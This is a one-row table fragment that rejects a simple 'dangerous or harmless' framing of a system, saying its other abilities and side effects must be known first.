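| The system is dangerous, or harmless | No. We need to know its other abilities and side effects |
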